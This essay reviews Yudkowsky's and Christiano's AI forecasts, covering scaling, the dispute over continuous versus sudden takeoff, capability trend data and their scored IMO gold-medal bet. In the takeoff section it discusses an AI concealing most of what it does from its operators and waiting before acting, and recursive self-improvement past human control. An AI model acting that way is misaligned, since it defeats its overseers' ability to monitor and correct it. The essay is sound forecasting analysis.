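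By 2026 language models had become very useful. They wrote a large share of the software at the companies that built them, and they had proved new results in mathematics, which paraphrasing can't explain. One of Yudkowsky's two expectations has therefore done badly, unless the training methods that companies have added since GPT-3 count as the missing idea. If the models are still shallow, he was wrong to suspect that shallow AI would stay below the bottom of the human range at science. If they are no longer shallow, then general intelligence, or something close to it, came from enlarging language models and training them further, with far less computing power than the run he had doubted in 2021.

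### His account of the mistake

Yudkowsky had by then admitted a larger error. In comments dated 18 September 2021, which Bensinger, Tallinn and Yudkowsky later published, he wrote that deep learning over the 2010s "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than he had suggested in his arguments with Hanson.

Yudkowsky told Ngo that in 2008 he had concentrated on recursive self-improvement because it was the most interesting way for AI to become powerful and his best answer to Hanson. He had missed that Hanson's objections could fail earlier and "in a more boring way", when companies used 10,000 specialized chips on a problem and got results. He partly blamed the audience, because so many people had agreed with Hanson that he thought about whether progress might be slower than he expected and hardly at all about whether it might be faster. He still thought the self-improvement argument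 was correct, but that results from large amounts of hardware had come first.

Ngo replied that the argument was incorrect, not just about the wrong subject, because it relied on the unstated assumption that nothing else would come first. Yudkowsky agreed and said the lesson was to state such assumptions explicitly. He also said he had only ever meant self-improvement to explain how AI would go far beyond human level, not how it would reach human level.

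The 2008 debate only partly supports that, because the AI in his basement scenario starts redesigning itself before it has learned most of what people know. He also did more than leave something out, since language models came close to an outcome he had said would count against him.

Yudkowsky's admission is to his credit, and it also shows how his later view became harder to test. In the September comments, he and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds work on AI risk, agreed on the image of a slide that leads to an edge. On the slide, developers make AI more capable with larger and longer training runs. Past the edge, the AI improves itself to superintelligence. Yudkowsky said his model did not strongly constrain how fast the slide would go, only that an AI that slid far enough would go over. This view is equally consistent with fast scaling, slow scaling and a plateau.

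### "Far to the Eliezer side"

Yudkowsky nevertheless counted language models as a point in his favor against Hanson. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him telling Ngo that "reality was far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer on the Eliezer-Robin axis". As he remembered the debate, Hanson thought AI would need separate training for many specific domains, while Yudkowsky had pointed out that people design cars without a brain region for car design. GPT-3 then turned out to be simpler in design and more general than even Yudkowsky had argued.

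1a3orn searched the text of the debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and did not find this argument. The nearest passage, about AI that could do biology research, concerns the breadth of an AI's abilities and does not address whether its design would be simple. Yudkowsky's estimate that only about ten insights were missing doesn't settle that question either, because, as 1a3orn points out, rockets rest on a few basic ideas and are still complicated machines. 1a3orn concluded that neither man had been clear enough to take credit for predicting the result.

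This is a fair reading of the debate, but it partly misses Yudkowsky's claim. He said that he had argued for broad generality from complicated designs, that Hanson had argued for less generality, and that the outcome was further in his direction than either had argued. He did not claim to have predicted simple designs. The passage about biology research supports his account of his own position, and Hanson's remark that feeding raw data into the right architecture was "pure fantasy" supports his account of Hanson's.

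One commenter on LessWrong called Yudkowsky's description of his debate with Hanson misleading, saying that deep learning was mostly orthogonal to the dispute and contradicted both men in different ways. That seems more accurate. Single systems turned out to have a wider range of abilities than Hanson expected, but building them took more hardware and human writing than Yudkowsky expected. Whether events favored Yudkowsky or Hanson therefore depends on which of these two questions we use to compare them.

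Even on generality alone, Yudkowsky earns credit only relative to Hanson. Suppose that in 2008 Yudkowsky would have given a 5% chance to one simple network learning to translate, write code and discuss law from raw text, and Hanson 1%. Yudkowsky would then have outscored Hanson by 2.3 bits, although the result would have astonished both of them. Neither man gave such a probability. A later reviewer of 1a3orn's post compared predictions of this kind to astrology, because people were still arguing about what they meant after the outcome was known.

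### After ChatGPT and GPT-4

In February 2023, a few weeks before GPT-4 came out, Yudkowsky still did not think that language models alone would be enough. The *Full Transcript* of his interview with the podcast *Bankless* shows him saying that a system like ChatGPT could not end the world by itself, but that the money pouring into the field might lead to something that could. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, a reply to that interview, understood him to mean that the existing methods were too unreliable even for significant economic contributions. If he did mean that, he was wrong, because within three years companies were earning tens of billions of dollars a year from language models. The reply rejected his case for doom and was much more optimistic about what the existing methods could do. Among these writers, at least, those who expected more from scaling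 were not more inclined to expect catastrophe.

In an interview at the end of March 2023, he said that GPT-4 was in some ways a bit beyond where he had thought this approach would scale, and that it had been very hard to predict how fast these systems gained abilities. On another podcast that spring, he agreed that his intuition about neural networks had been wrong. People on LessWrong disputed how broad this admission was, because "neural networks" covers many designs and he may have doubted only some of them.

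In the March interview, he also made one of his few statements about language models that can be roughly scored. He said he didn't know what would happen if somebody built GPT-5, but he thought it more than 50% likely that it would not end the world. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it did not end the world. If "more than half" meant 60%, a forecaster who had said 99% would have outscored him by about 0.7 bits, and even one who was completely certain would have outscored him by less than one bit. The test is also weaker than it looks because in 2023 the name "GPT-5" suggested another hundredfold increase in training compute, and the increase for the model OpenAI eventually released under that name was far smaller.

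In an August 2024 interview, Branwen still attributed progress in AI to computing power, data, and trial and error, and pointed to GPT-3 as the decisive public evidence. Kokotajlo also based his 2021 scenario on continued scaling. The systems of 2026 are much less surprising given these two men's views than given Yudkowsky's views in 2008, or even in 2021.

But those systems differ from GPT-3 in more than size. After training a model on text, companies now use large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and its successes are strengthened. They also let it compute for longer before it answers. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that companies now use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for the original text training, though he based this only on what people post on Twitter. People who expected scaling to be enough can count this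 as more scaling, with computing power going into a second kind of training, while those who expected it to fall short can count it as the missing new idea. Yudkowsky never said in advance what would qualify as going beyond "Stack More Layers". The change seems easier to reconcile with Branwen's view than with Yudkowsky's, because Branwen had already suggested in 2020, though as a question, that developers would combine bigger language models with reinforcement learning.

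## Jumps or trends: the dispute over continuous progress

GPT-3's loss was about what the scaling curve had predicted, so progress looked steady by that measure. But its new skills surprised even people who followed the field closely, and they looked like a jump. In a series of written discussions in the autumn of 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued over which measure is the better guide to takeoff.

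### What each side expects

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He therefore expected somebody to build a slightly worse AGI first, and thought it would change the world almost as much. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. AI Impacts also quotes him as expecting an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

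The definition specifies the order of events but doesn't limit their speed. The LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can fully replace human workers and its output triples every year. The table shows this example with human output fixed at 100.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
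| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. Total output then doubles again in the fifth year. This counts as a slow takeoff, although AI output grows from about 1% of human output to three times human output in those five years, and total growth looks normal in the first year.

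Yudkowsky expected no such warning. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he said that in his main scenario world output keeps growing at about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He thought regulation and slow institutions would keep weaker AI from changing the economy much. For example, a company could already design a vaccine in a day, but would then wait far longer for permission to sell it. World output is also the sum of many interdependent activities, so a breakthrough in one barely raises the total. A powerful enough AI could avoid these limits by building its own technology outside the human economy.

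The usual names for the two positions cause confusion. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that a smooth takeoff could well take less calendar time than a sudden one, because more AI would be in use early on to speed up progress. Christiano had similarly written that slower takeoff means faster progress. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous, because people who expected a slow takeoff usually also expected more time to pass between 2021 and AI's large effects.

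The two men's expectations for the years before takeoff differ roughly as follows.

| Before takeoff | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World output | Very likely a year of 10% growth, and later a doubling in four years | Close to its usual trend until the end |
| Investment | Trillions of dollars, spent on the kind of AI that leads to takeoff | Possibly large, but the decisive system may be an odd prototype off to one side |
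| Income from Codex, OpenAI's programming model | Under $10 million a year at first, then doubling yearly | Neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two would be very surprising |
| The range of human ability | AI moves through it slowly on many tasks | AI moves through it quickly |

### Do weaker versions have weaker effects?

Yudkowsky agreed that a weaker AI would come before a very powerful one, but he denied that the weaker AI's effect would be proportionate to its capability. He knew of no cryptocurrency that had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and did a tenth of its business. He argued that an AI able to hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would wait, while one that could hide everything might act.

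His favorite comparison was with a nuclear reactor, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If every neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, then after 10,000 generations

$$0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.00005$$

of the original number remain. With 1.001 new ones, the number has instead grown about 22,000 times. The two reactors are almost the same, but one dies down and the other runs away. Yudkowsky thought an AI that improves itself could cross such a threshold within a month, or even an hour.

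Christiano answered that people are already improving AI, so AI's own contribution will add to existing growth, whereas in the reactor nothing else keeps the reaction going below the threshold. He expected AI to take over the work when it became about as fast as the people doing it. If AI's output had been doubling every year, the next doublings might take six months and then three. That is very fast, but it starts from a rate that observers can measure in advance.

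In the discussion recorded by Christiano and colleagues, Cotra helped Christiano and Yudkowsky state their disagreement more exactly. Suppose one AI could carry out a takeoff by itself in two years and another could do it in two hours. Everyone agreed that the slower AI would come first. Christiano guessed that the time needed would halve about once a year. Going from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so the faster AI would arrive about 13 years after the slower one, long after the slower one had finished. Yudkowsky thought the gap might be less than two years. As Cotra put it, Yudkowsky expected the time needed to drop from infinity straight to a fairly small number, while Christiano expected it to drop to a large number and then keep falling.

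Christiano also asked for historical technologies, other than nuclear weapons, that had arrived as abruptly as Yudkowsky expected AGI to. Yudkowsky offered the Wright brothers' airplane. Christiano replied that airplanes had to become much better before they mattered, and that by then they were an industry. This is a good answer, and Yudkowsky's best response was that he was "straight-up expecting AGI to be different" from earlier technologies. That may be true, but as Christiano pointed out, it left Yudkowsky without a prediction about AI that anyone could check before takeoff.

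### How to measure a jump

The method used above for Go programs, counting how many years of usual progress happened at once, works for any measure:

$$\text{years ahead of trend} = \frac{\text{new value} - \text{value predicted by the trend}}{\text{earlier gain per year}}.$$

AI Impacts calls a jump of more than ten years substantial and one of more than a hundred years large. Epoch's Capabilities Index offers an example from AI. On its scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150 by definition. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI gives it 135.8. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been released twelve weeks, or 0.23 years, earlier, and Epoch AI puts the earlier rate of progress at about 8 points a year. The jump was therefore

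$$\frac{135.8 - (130.0 + 0.23 \times 8)}{8} \approx 0.5 \text{ years}.$$

This figure depends heavily on its inputs, though all the estimates here are far below ten years. The jump is 0.6 years if measured with o1-mini, a smaller model that came out on the same day and scored 136.6. Epoch estimates that models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, and at that rate o1-mini was almost 0.9 years ahead. The uncertainty in o1-preview's score makes an even larger difference. Epoch's 90% range for it is 132.2 to 139.3, which at 8 points a year puts the jump anywhere from almost zero to more than eleven months.

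But ten years is a very high threshold in a field that moves this fast, and an advance could transform AI without counting as a substantial discontinuity. At the index's recent rate of about 14 points a year, a jump equal to three years of progress would be 42 points, more than the distance from GPT-4 to the best model of June 2026.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* found 88 substantial jumps in the history of technology, 39 of them large, and traced them to 63 events. Only ten events produced a large jump that held up under different ways of measuring it. The researchers mostly looked at cases that people had suggested because they seemed discontinuous, so these numbers don't measure how common jumps are among technologies in general. The results also depend heavily on the choice of trend. For example, the size of the British navy's largest warships jumped repeatedly between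 1637 and 1876 relative to a linear or exponential trend, but not relative to a hyperbolic one, which gets steeper faster than an exponential.

Whether progress looks like a jump or a trend also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons were an enormous jump in explosive power per kilogram, but Yudkowsky remarked that they might look like part of the existing trend on a graph of destruction per dollar spent by the whole arms industry.

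### What the broad measures show

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress on its index accelerated by 90% in April 2024. The pace has been steady since the first reasoning models. The best score rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of AI capability, fitting each curve to earlier data and checking how well it predicted later results. For three of the measures, the best fit was one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several steadily accelerating curves also fitted well, so the data can't show whether AI has settled into a faster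 pace or is still speeding up. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning puzzles that allow only five attempts, showed no acceleration. Epoch warned that the other three concentrate on mathematics and programming, where computers can easily check answers and companies have trained their models hardest.

A change of slope like this fits gradualism, which allows progress to accelerate. It supports Yudkowsky only loosely, in that a new method did make a noticeable difference within months.

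The steadiness since then is weaker evidence against a later jump than it looks. The website Reducing Suffering gives the example of an economy made of 100 equal parts. If one part suddenly became ten times as productive, the total would rise by only 9%. A jump on one test would likewise barely move an index of many tests. The index would also give no warning of a threshold that AI had not reached yet, just as the two reactors in Yudkowsky's comparison look alike until one starts to run away. Suppose a gradualist had given a 90% chance to two years of steady progress on the index and a follower of Yudkowsky had given 75%. That progress would favor the gradualist's view by only about a quarter of a bit of evidence.

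METR, a research group that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks. It then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, called the model's *time horizon*.

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates put the recent doubling time closer to four months. Epoch looked for a break in the same kind of data and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

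METR also considers time-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its collection has too few tasks that long. When it tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. A model exactly on trend and a model far above it could both get that result, so the measure could not detect a jump in the range where evidence of one would have been most useful.

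### Sudden rises on single tests

Individual tests can look quite different. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September under the foundation's standard setup. (Astra scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own tools for managing its memory, so that figure is not comparable.)

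This apparent jump does not show up on Epoch's index. Claude Opus 4.6, the model that scored 0.5%, has 155.0 on the index, and Claude Opus 5 has 161.6. That gain of 6.6 points in five and a half months is almost exactly the usual rate.

A debate about language models from a few years earlier helps explain how both can be true. Jason Wei and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, models did little better than chance until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply. Nobody could have predicted the improvement by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

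Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose an answer has ten parts and counts only if all ten are right. A model that gets each part right with probability $p$ then scores $p^{10}$:

| Chance of getting each part right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1% |
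| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

When a test gives no partial credit, a model's score can stay near zero and then jump even though its skill is improving steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities on one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules that gave no partial credit. When they gave partial credit on arithmetic problems, the scores rose smoothly.

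Some thresholds in ability seem to be real, but researchers can sometimes predict them. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tests models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a particular value, even with smoother scoring. Charlie Snell and colleagues found the same year that training small models directly on a task makes the ability appear earlier. In some cases, they could use this to predict whether the ability would appear in a model trained with up to four times as much computing power.

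Schaeffer's result gives gradualists only limited support. A program that is 95% correct may not run, and its user cares only about whether it runs. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that anyone who searches a process for a step that looks continuous will find one, and that the world can still change abruptly. A smooth quantity is useful for forecasting only if someone identifies it in advance.

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't refute gradualism either. In his recorded discussion of EfficientZero with Yudkowsky, Christiano allowed for jumps in areas where few people were working, and a new test that few companies have prepared for is such an area. There are also many tests, and if each of 50 independent tests had a 5% chance of a jump in a given year, the chance of at least one jump would be 92%.

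### From the village idiot to Einstein

Yudkowsky's expectation of a sudden change rests partly on an argument in his 2008 paper, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He argued that a "village idiot" and Einstein, whom people think of as opposite extremes, are almost the same point on a scale of intelligence that also includes mice, chimpanzees and possible machines. His reason was that all people have nearly the same brain design. An AI might therefore improve for years while still seeming stupid, and then pass every human in a very short time.

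AI has already crossed the human range at several tasks, so part of this dispute can be checked. Programs played full games of chess badly in the late 1950s, and Deep Blue beat the world champion about forty years later, in 1997. The same progress in Go took more than thirty years, so neither transition was quick for people watching.

AI crossed the upper part of the range of human skill faster, and the time it takes has been shrinking. A chess program first earned a master's rating in 1983, fourteen years before Deep Blue's victory. Go programs took about four years to advance from strong amateur level to better than the best professionals. The language model GPT-4 correctly answered 39% of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions published in November 2023. Skilled people without training in the subject answered 34% correctly with the Internet to help them, and specialists answered 65%.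 Ten months after the test was published, OpenAI reported that its o1 model had beaten specialists on the hardest part.

Gradualism can simply explain this trend, even though it might seem to favor Yudkowsky. If crossing the human range at some task always takes 10,000 times as much effective compute, the crossing takes about 23 years when effective compute grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, roughly what better chips alone provided for much of the history of computer chess. It takes about four years at the 10.7 times a year that Epoch measured for recent AI. The range is equally wide in both cases, but AI crosses it sooner in the second because people spend much more on the attempt. The range also looks narrower in a test of knowledge, which language models get from their training text, than in long projects.

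Yudkowsky could answer that he meant general intelligence and that none of these tests measures it. His main evidence was biological. In 2021 he argued that if a bigger brain were enough, large dinosaurs should have become intelligent long ago, since they could have carried one with little extra burden. Elephants have brains three to four times as heavy as ours. He concluded that some late improvement in the brain's design had made extra size much more valuable to our ancestors. Cotra and Christiano thought elephants might have fewer connections between their brain cells, and Cotra suggested that intelligence may not have helped most animals very much. Christiano added that chimpanzees are exceptionally clever and that brain size had been growing quickly in primates and birds, so any such change probably came well before humans appeared. He also argued that chimpanzees were never selected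 for usefulness, whereas companies will try to make every early AI as useful as they can.

The success of scaling supports Christiano here. Yudkowsky said that if human intelligence had come from adding more of the same, with predictable gains, intelligence would be less scary and less different than he thought. Language models have improved in roughly that way for years, though they are not brains and their training methods have also changed.

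AI also may not have a single place on Yudkowsky's scale. In 2021 he considered GPT-3 far below a person at the tenth percentile. By 2026 models could prove new theorems, but companies still needed people to direct and correct much of their AI's research. If this counts as crossing the human range, the crossing has taken more than five years and is not finished. That is faster than most people expected in 2021, but slow enough for the whole world to watch. If the models still lack what Yudkowsky means by intelligence, his view has not yet been tested.

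### Revenue, investment and world output

Christiano's forecast for Codex was far too low. Income that started at $10 million in 2021 and doubled every year would have reached $160 million in 2025. Late that year, Anthropic announced that its programming tool Claude Code alone was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, about six months after its general release. Yudkowsky had said that if he were betting on a big jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated business "like Codex or anime waifus" (the second being romantic chatbots). He deserves some credit for naming the right industry, though he made no bet and said that stagnation wouldn't surprise him much. Christiano was right that the money would come from a field where many companies were already competing.

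Christiano was wrong about Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI. Yudkowsky asked how the company could keep such a large lead and charge such high prices if rich markets close gaps quickly. Christiano guessed that the lead would not last and that Nvidia's markup would shrink. Five years later Nvidia still dominated the market, and Fortune reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion.

Christiano did better on total investment. He described a future in which companies spent hundreds of billions and then trillions of dollars on AI, funded partly by trillions in revenue. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. By 2026 four American companies planned to spend about $725 billion in one year, mostly on data centers, according to Tom's Hardware. Spending is still below the trillions a year that Christiano described, and revenue is much further behind, but both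 have risen a long way toward his figures.

AI has hardly affected world output. Press reports from August 2026 put OpenAI's revenue at more than $40 billion a year and Anthropic's at more than $65 billion, which together come to less than 0.1% of a world economy of roughly $120 trillion. As Yudkowsky pointed out, revenue understates what AI adds, because competition lets customers keep part of the value. Even so, AI's share would have to grow more than ninefold to reach the first row of the table of AI output above, where world growth still looks normal. The normal growth figures of 2026 are therefore what one would expect on either man's view.

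A year of 10% growth in world output would separate them much better. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth would sound much more like Christiano's story coming true, if AI clearly caused it and it was not just a recovery from a recession. He and Christiano looked for a matching event that would favor Yudkowsky but did not settle on one. Christiano observed that Yudkowsky could not win on the growth question until the world ended.

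## The bet on a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky found one disagreement that they could settle before any AI catastrophe. In November 2021 they compared their expectations for AI performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for the best secondary-school students. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems, writing out full proofs. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42, and about one contestant in ten wins gold.

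### The terms

*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, February 2022) set out the terms. The bet was on whether an AI built before the contest could win gold within the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of less than 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. They staked credit rather than money. Christiano wanted Yudkowsky to state a higher probability if he hoped to claim more than one bit of credit for a win, because Christiano would then gain more if no AI succeeded. Christiano treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16% after emailing him.

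Christiano made a second prediction, which he considered closer to his real view. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the four contests. To avoid arguing afterwards about which problem was hardest, he defined it as problem 6, with two exceptions. It would be problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things) and problem 6 was algebra.

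Christiano and Yudkowsky were predicting slightly different events. Christiano took his conditions from the IMO Grand Challenge, a challenge to build an AI that can win gold. Yudkowsky disliked its requirement that the AI be open-source before the contest, and said he was predicting that the "technical capability" would exist by the end of 2025. His version might have allowed an AI to attempt the July problems in December. Christiano later said he would have given such a version a probability of about 10%.

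He said so in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on the prediction site Manifold, when only the 2025 contest was left. He also explained how he would judge the outcome. He would accept proofs in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check, but would give no partial credit. The AI had to submit one proof per problem, and a company could not make a hundred attempts and report the best. If a company made its attempt within a week of the contest, he would assume it had not adjusted the system after seeing the problems, unless there were clear signs otherwise.

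### Why both men called it unlikely

Christiano had competed at the IMO himself. At first he thought that gold was well over five years away and that 2025 was out of reach. Within the week, he raised his probability after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. He later called his first reaction "a classic case of overestimating difficulty for tasks in your domain", and thought it had still lowered his final estimate.

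Christiano based his 8% on a fairly specific idea of how an AI might win gold. He thought a conventional theorem-proving program might manage geometry, some standard types of algebra and number theory, and problems 1 and 4, which are usually the easiest. Four complete solutions can be enough for gold in a year with a low threshold, and he thought a program with those skills would win gold in 10% to 20% of years. He considered it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems, because each tends to need its own idea.

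Yudkowsky published no comparable reasoning. He said "at least 16%" and added that he would have to think more and look at any available measurements. Christiano guessed that Yudkowsky had a broader distribution. That seems a fair guess, since Yudkowsky told Ngo around the same time that he could hardly ever use his model to predict what AI would do before AGI. On this reading, Yudkowsky said 16% because he was unwilling to rule gold out, but he still thought it probably wouldn't happen.

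Neither had much of a trend to extrapolate from, because few people had worked on theorem proving. Some specialists also underestimated AI progress. In 2021, Alexander Wei, who later led the OpenAI team that reached gold, predicted that by July 2025 the best AI would answer 30% of the questions on MATH, a much easier set of competition problems. He thought everyone else was too optimistic.

### Silver in 2024 and gold in 2025

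In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced a silver-medal score of 28, one point short of gold. Its program AlphaProof and a separate geometry program had together solved four of the six problems. People first translated the problems by hand into Lean, a formal language for proofs. When a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, AlphaProof generated several hundred guesses, ruled out many with simple counterexamples and tried to prove the rest.

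Christiano had said in advance that neither he nor Yudkowsky would gain from a bronze or silver, an outcome he gave about a 20% chance, so the silver medal favored neither of them. One more point would have made it a gold, but even that wouldn't have helped Yudkowsky, at least on Christiano's terms, because the system exceeded the time limit. A trader on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* pointed out that it had needed days.

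A gold medal then looked close, and the market price rose above 80% during the following year. It fell back to 45% by a few days before the 2025 contest, so even people who followed the question closely were unsure.

OpenAI announced on 19 July 2025 that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, and Google DeepMind announced its own result two days later. In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, the software developer Willison (2025) noted that both systems had solved the same five problems and scored 35, which was exactly the threshold for gold. Both companies used general language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and both said they had kept to the time limit.

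The evidence for the two results differed in strength. OpenAI ran its own test, in which the model had no internet access or other tools, and three former medalists marked the proofs. The olympiad's coordinators marked Google's proofs, but Google had given its model a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and some general advice on approaching olympiad problems.

The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such results with each other or with the students' scores. He said a team of ordinary contestants could do far better than usual if their leader gave them more time, let them work together, submitted only their best attempts, or quietly withdrew the team when it failed. He declined to comment on any result whose method the company had not disclosed in advance. Christiano's rules already covered several of these problems. They allowed a system to explore many approaches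 in parallel, as long as it chose its own final answer within the time limit. Google's result was also officially marked, so it seems enough to settle the bet even for someone who distrusts OpenAI's.

Christiano had promised to "concede or claim victory" based on a credible public announcement. Manifold's market could resolve as yes only if he or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, and a commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* reported that the market had resolved as yes "with Paul confirming". The two men had worded the bet differently, but a gold medal in July satisfied both versions.

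### The score

Yudkowsky gained the full bit at stake, since $\log_2(0.16/0.08) = 1$.

If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained

$$\log_2\frac{1-0.08}{1-0.16} = \log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84} \approx 0.13 \text{ bits},$$

which he rounded to an eighth. The stakes were unequal because both men expected no gold, and Christiano would have deserved little credit for being slightly more confident of it.

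Yudkowsky and Christiano could never have expected to learn much from the bet. If Yudkowsky's 16% was right, his expected gain was $0.16 \times 1 - 0.84 \times 0.13$, or about 0.05 bits. If Christiano's 8% was right, his expected gain was about 0.04 bits. Yudkowsky gained a full bit because the result was one that both men had forecast as unlikely.

The bet also only compares Yudkowsky with Christiano. In absolute terms both men did badly, since each gave less than a one-in-six chance to something that happened. A forecast of 50% would have outscored Yudkowsky's by about 1.6 bits. One trader reported pushing the Manifold price down from 58% to 40% in the market's first weeks, and even at 40% the market outscored Yudkowsky by 1.3 bits. The market was new and used play money, so its price is weak evidence of what informed people thought.

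Christiano's account of expert opinion is more damaging to Yudkowsky's claim to special foresight. He believed that most people working in deep learning would side with Yudkowsky and give a probability even higher than 16%, while most academics in AI would probably side with his own view. He said this made him uneasy, because he would have preferred a bet in which Yudkowsky held the more unusual opinion. Yudkowsky's forecast was better than that of Christiano, the best-known gradualist, but if Christiano was right about deep-learning researchers, it was more cautious than the typical forecast of the people building these systems.

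Christiano first wrote that a win for Yudkowsky should double the weight given to Yudkowsky's views relative to his own. One reader called this far too strong, since neither man had put much effort into the question, and suggested raising Yudkowsky's weight by about 5%. Christiano largely agreed and moved the passage to a footnote. He said the bet compared a few hours of thought by each man, while people wanted to know whose model of AI was better. This is a good reason to discount the bet as evidence, but it applies equally to most of the informal predictions that people cite for or against Yudkowsky.

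### The hardest problem

The outcome of the second prediction favored Christiano. In 2025 problem 3 was number theory and problem 6 was combinatorics, so his rule selected problem 6, which neither OpenAI nor Google solved.

AlphaProof solved problem 6 in the 2024 contest, but problem 3 counts as that year's hardest problem under the second exception in Christiano's rule. The exception applies because problem 6 was a functional equation, which counts as algebra, and problem 3 was combinatorics. DeepMind's programs solved neither problem 3 nor the year's other combinatorics problem. The time limit would also have ruled out their solution to problem 6.

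Nobody announced a qualifying result in 2022 or 2023, so the event that Christiano had given a 4% chance did not happen. Yudkowsky had not given a probability, so he lost nothing. If he had doubled Christiano's figure here too, to 8%, Christiano would have scored only 0.06 bits better than him.

In 2022, two commenters criticized the rule for opposite reasons. One thought solving the "hardest" problem was more likely than winning gold, because the organizers choose problems that are hard for people, and a computer might solve one in a single step. He gave an inequality from 2005 as an example. The other, who had been on the jury of a similar contest, thought gold was much easier. He pointed to the 2015 olympiad, where he believed a specialized program might have scored 35 without being able to attempt problem 6, which was combinatorics. In 2025, AI systems scored 35 and failed on problem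 6, again a combinatorics problem, but they were general systems rather than the specialized program he had in mind.

Christiano had said that he was most confident about the hardest problems, and that winning gold depended more on luck. He was wrong about the medal but right about AI's limit on the hardest problems, which he thought mattered more. This makes his loss less serious, but the medal was the only question for which both men gave a probability.

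### What Christiano had said he would conclude

Before anyone knew the result, Christiano wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff, meaning a very fast one, from 30% to perhaps 50%. He would also take a gold as some evidence for Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict, since he thought he knew enough that a gold would surprise him.

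The change on takeoff is large. Going from 30% to 50% raises the odds by a factor of

$$\frac{0.5/0.5}{0.3/0.7} \approx 2.3,$$

more than the factor of two by which Yudkowsky won. Christiano's reason was that a gold would suggest that engineering effort and social facts, such as whether anyone bothers to try, limit takeoff more than the slow and smooth scaling of machine learning does. If so, capability could rise quickly once people put in the effort.

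He also said that a gold would reveal little about the nature of intelligence, because he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. It could not test trend extrapolation, because there was no trend to extrapolate. It would not test his belief that progress is continuous in crowded areas, because theorem proving had attracted little investment. Theorem proving also had too little economic importance to test his expectation of huge investment before takeoff. If AI won gold in only some years and without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened, he would change his mind in the same direction but by less.

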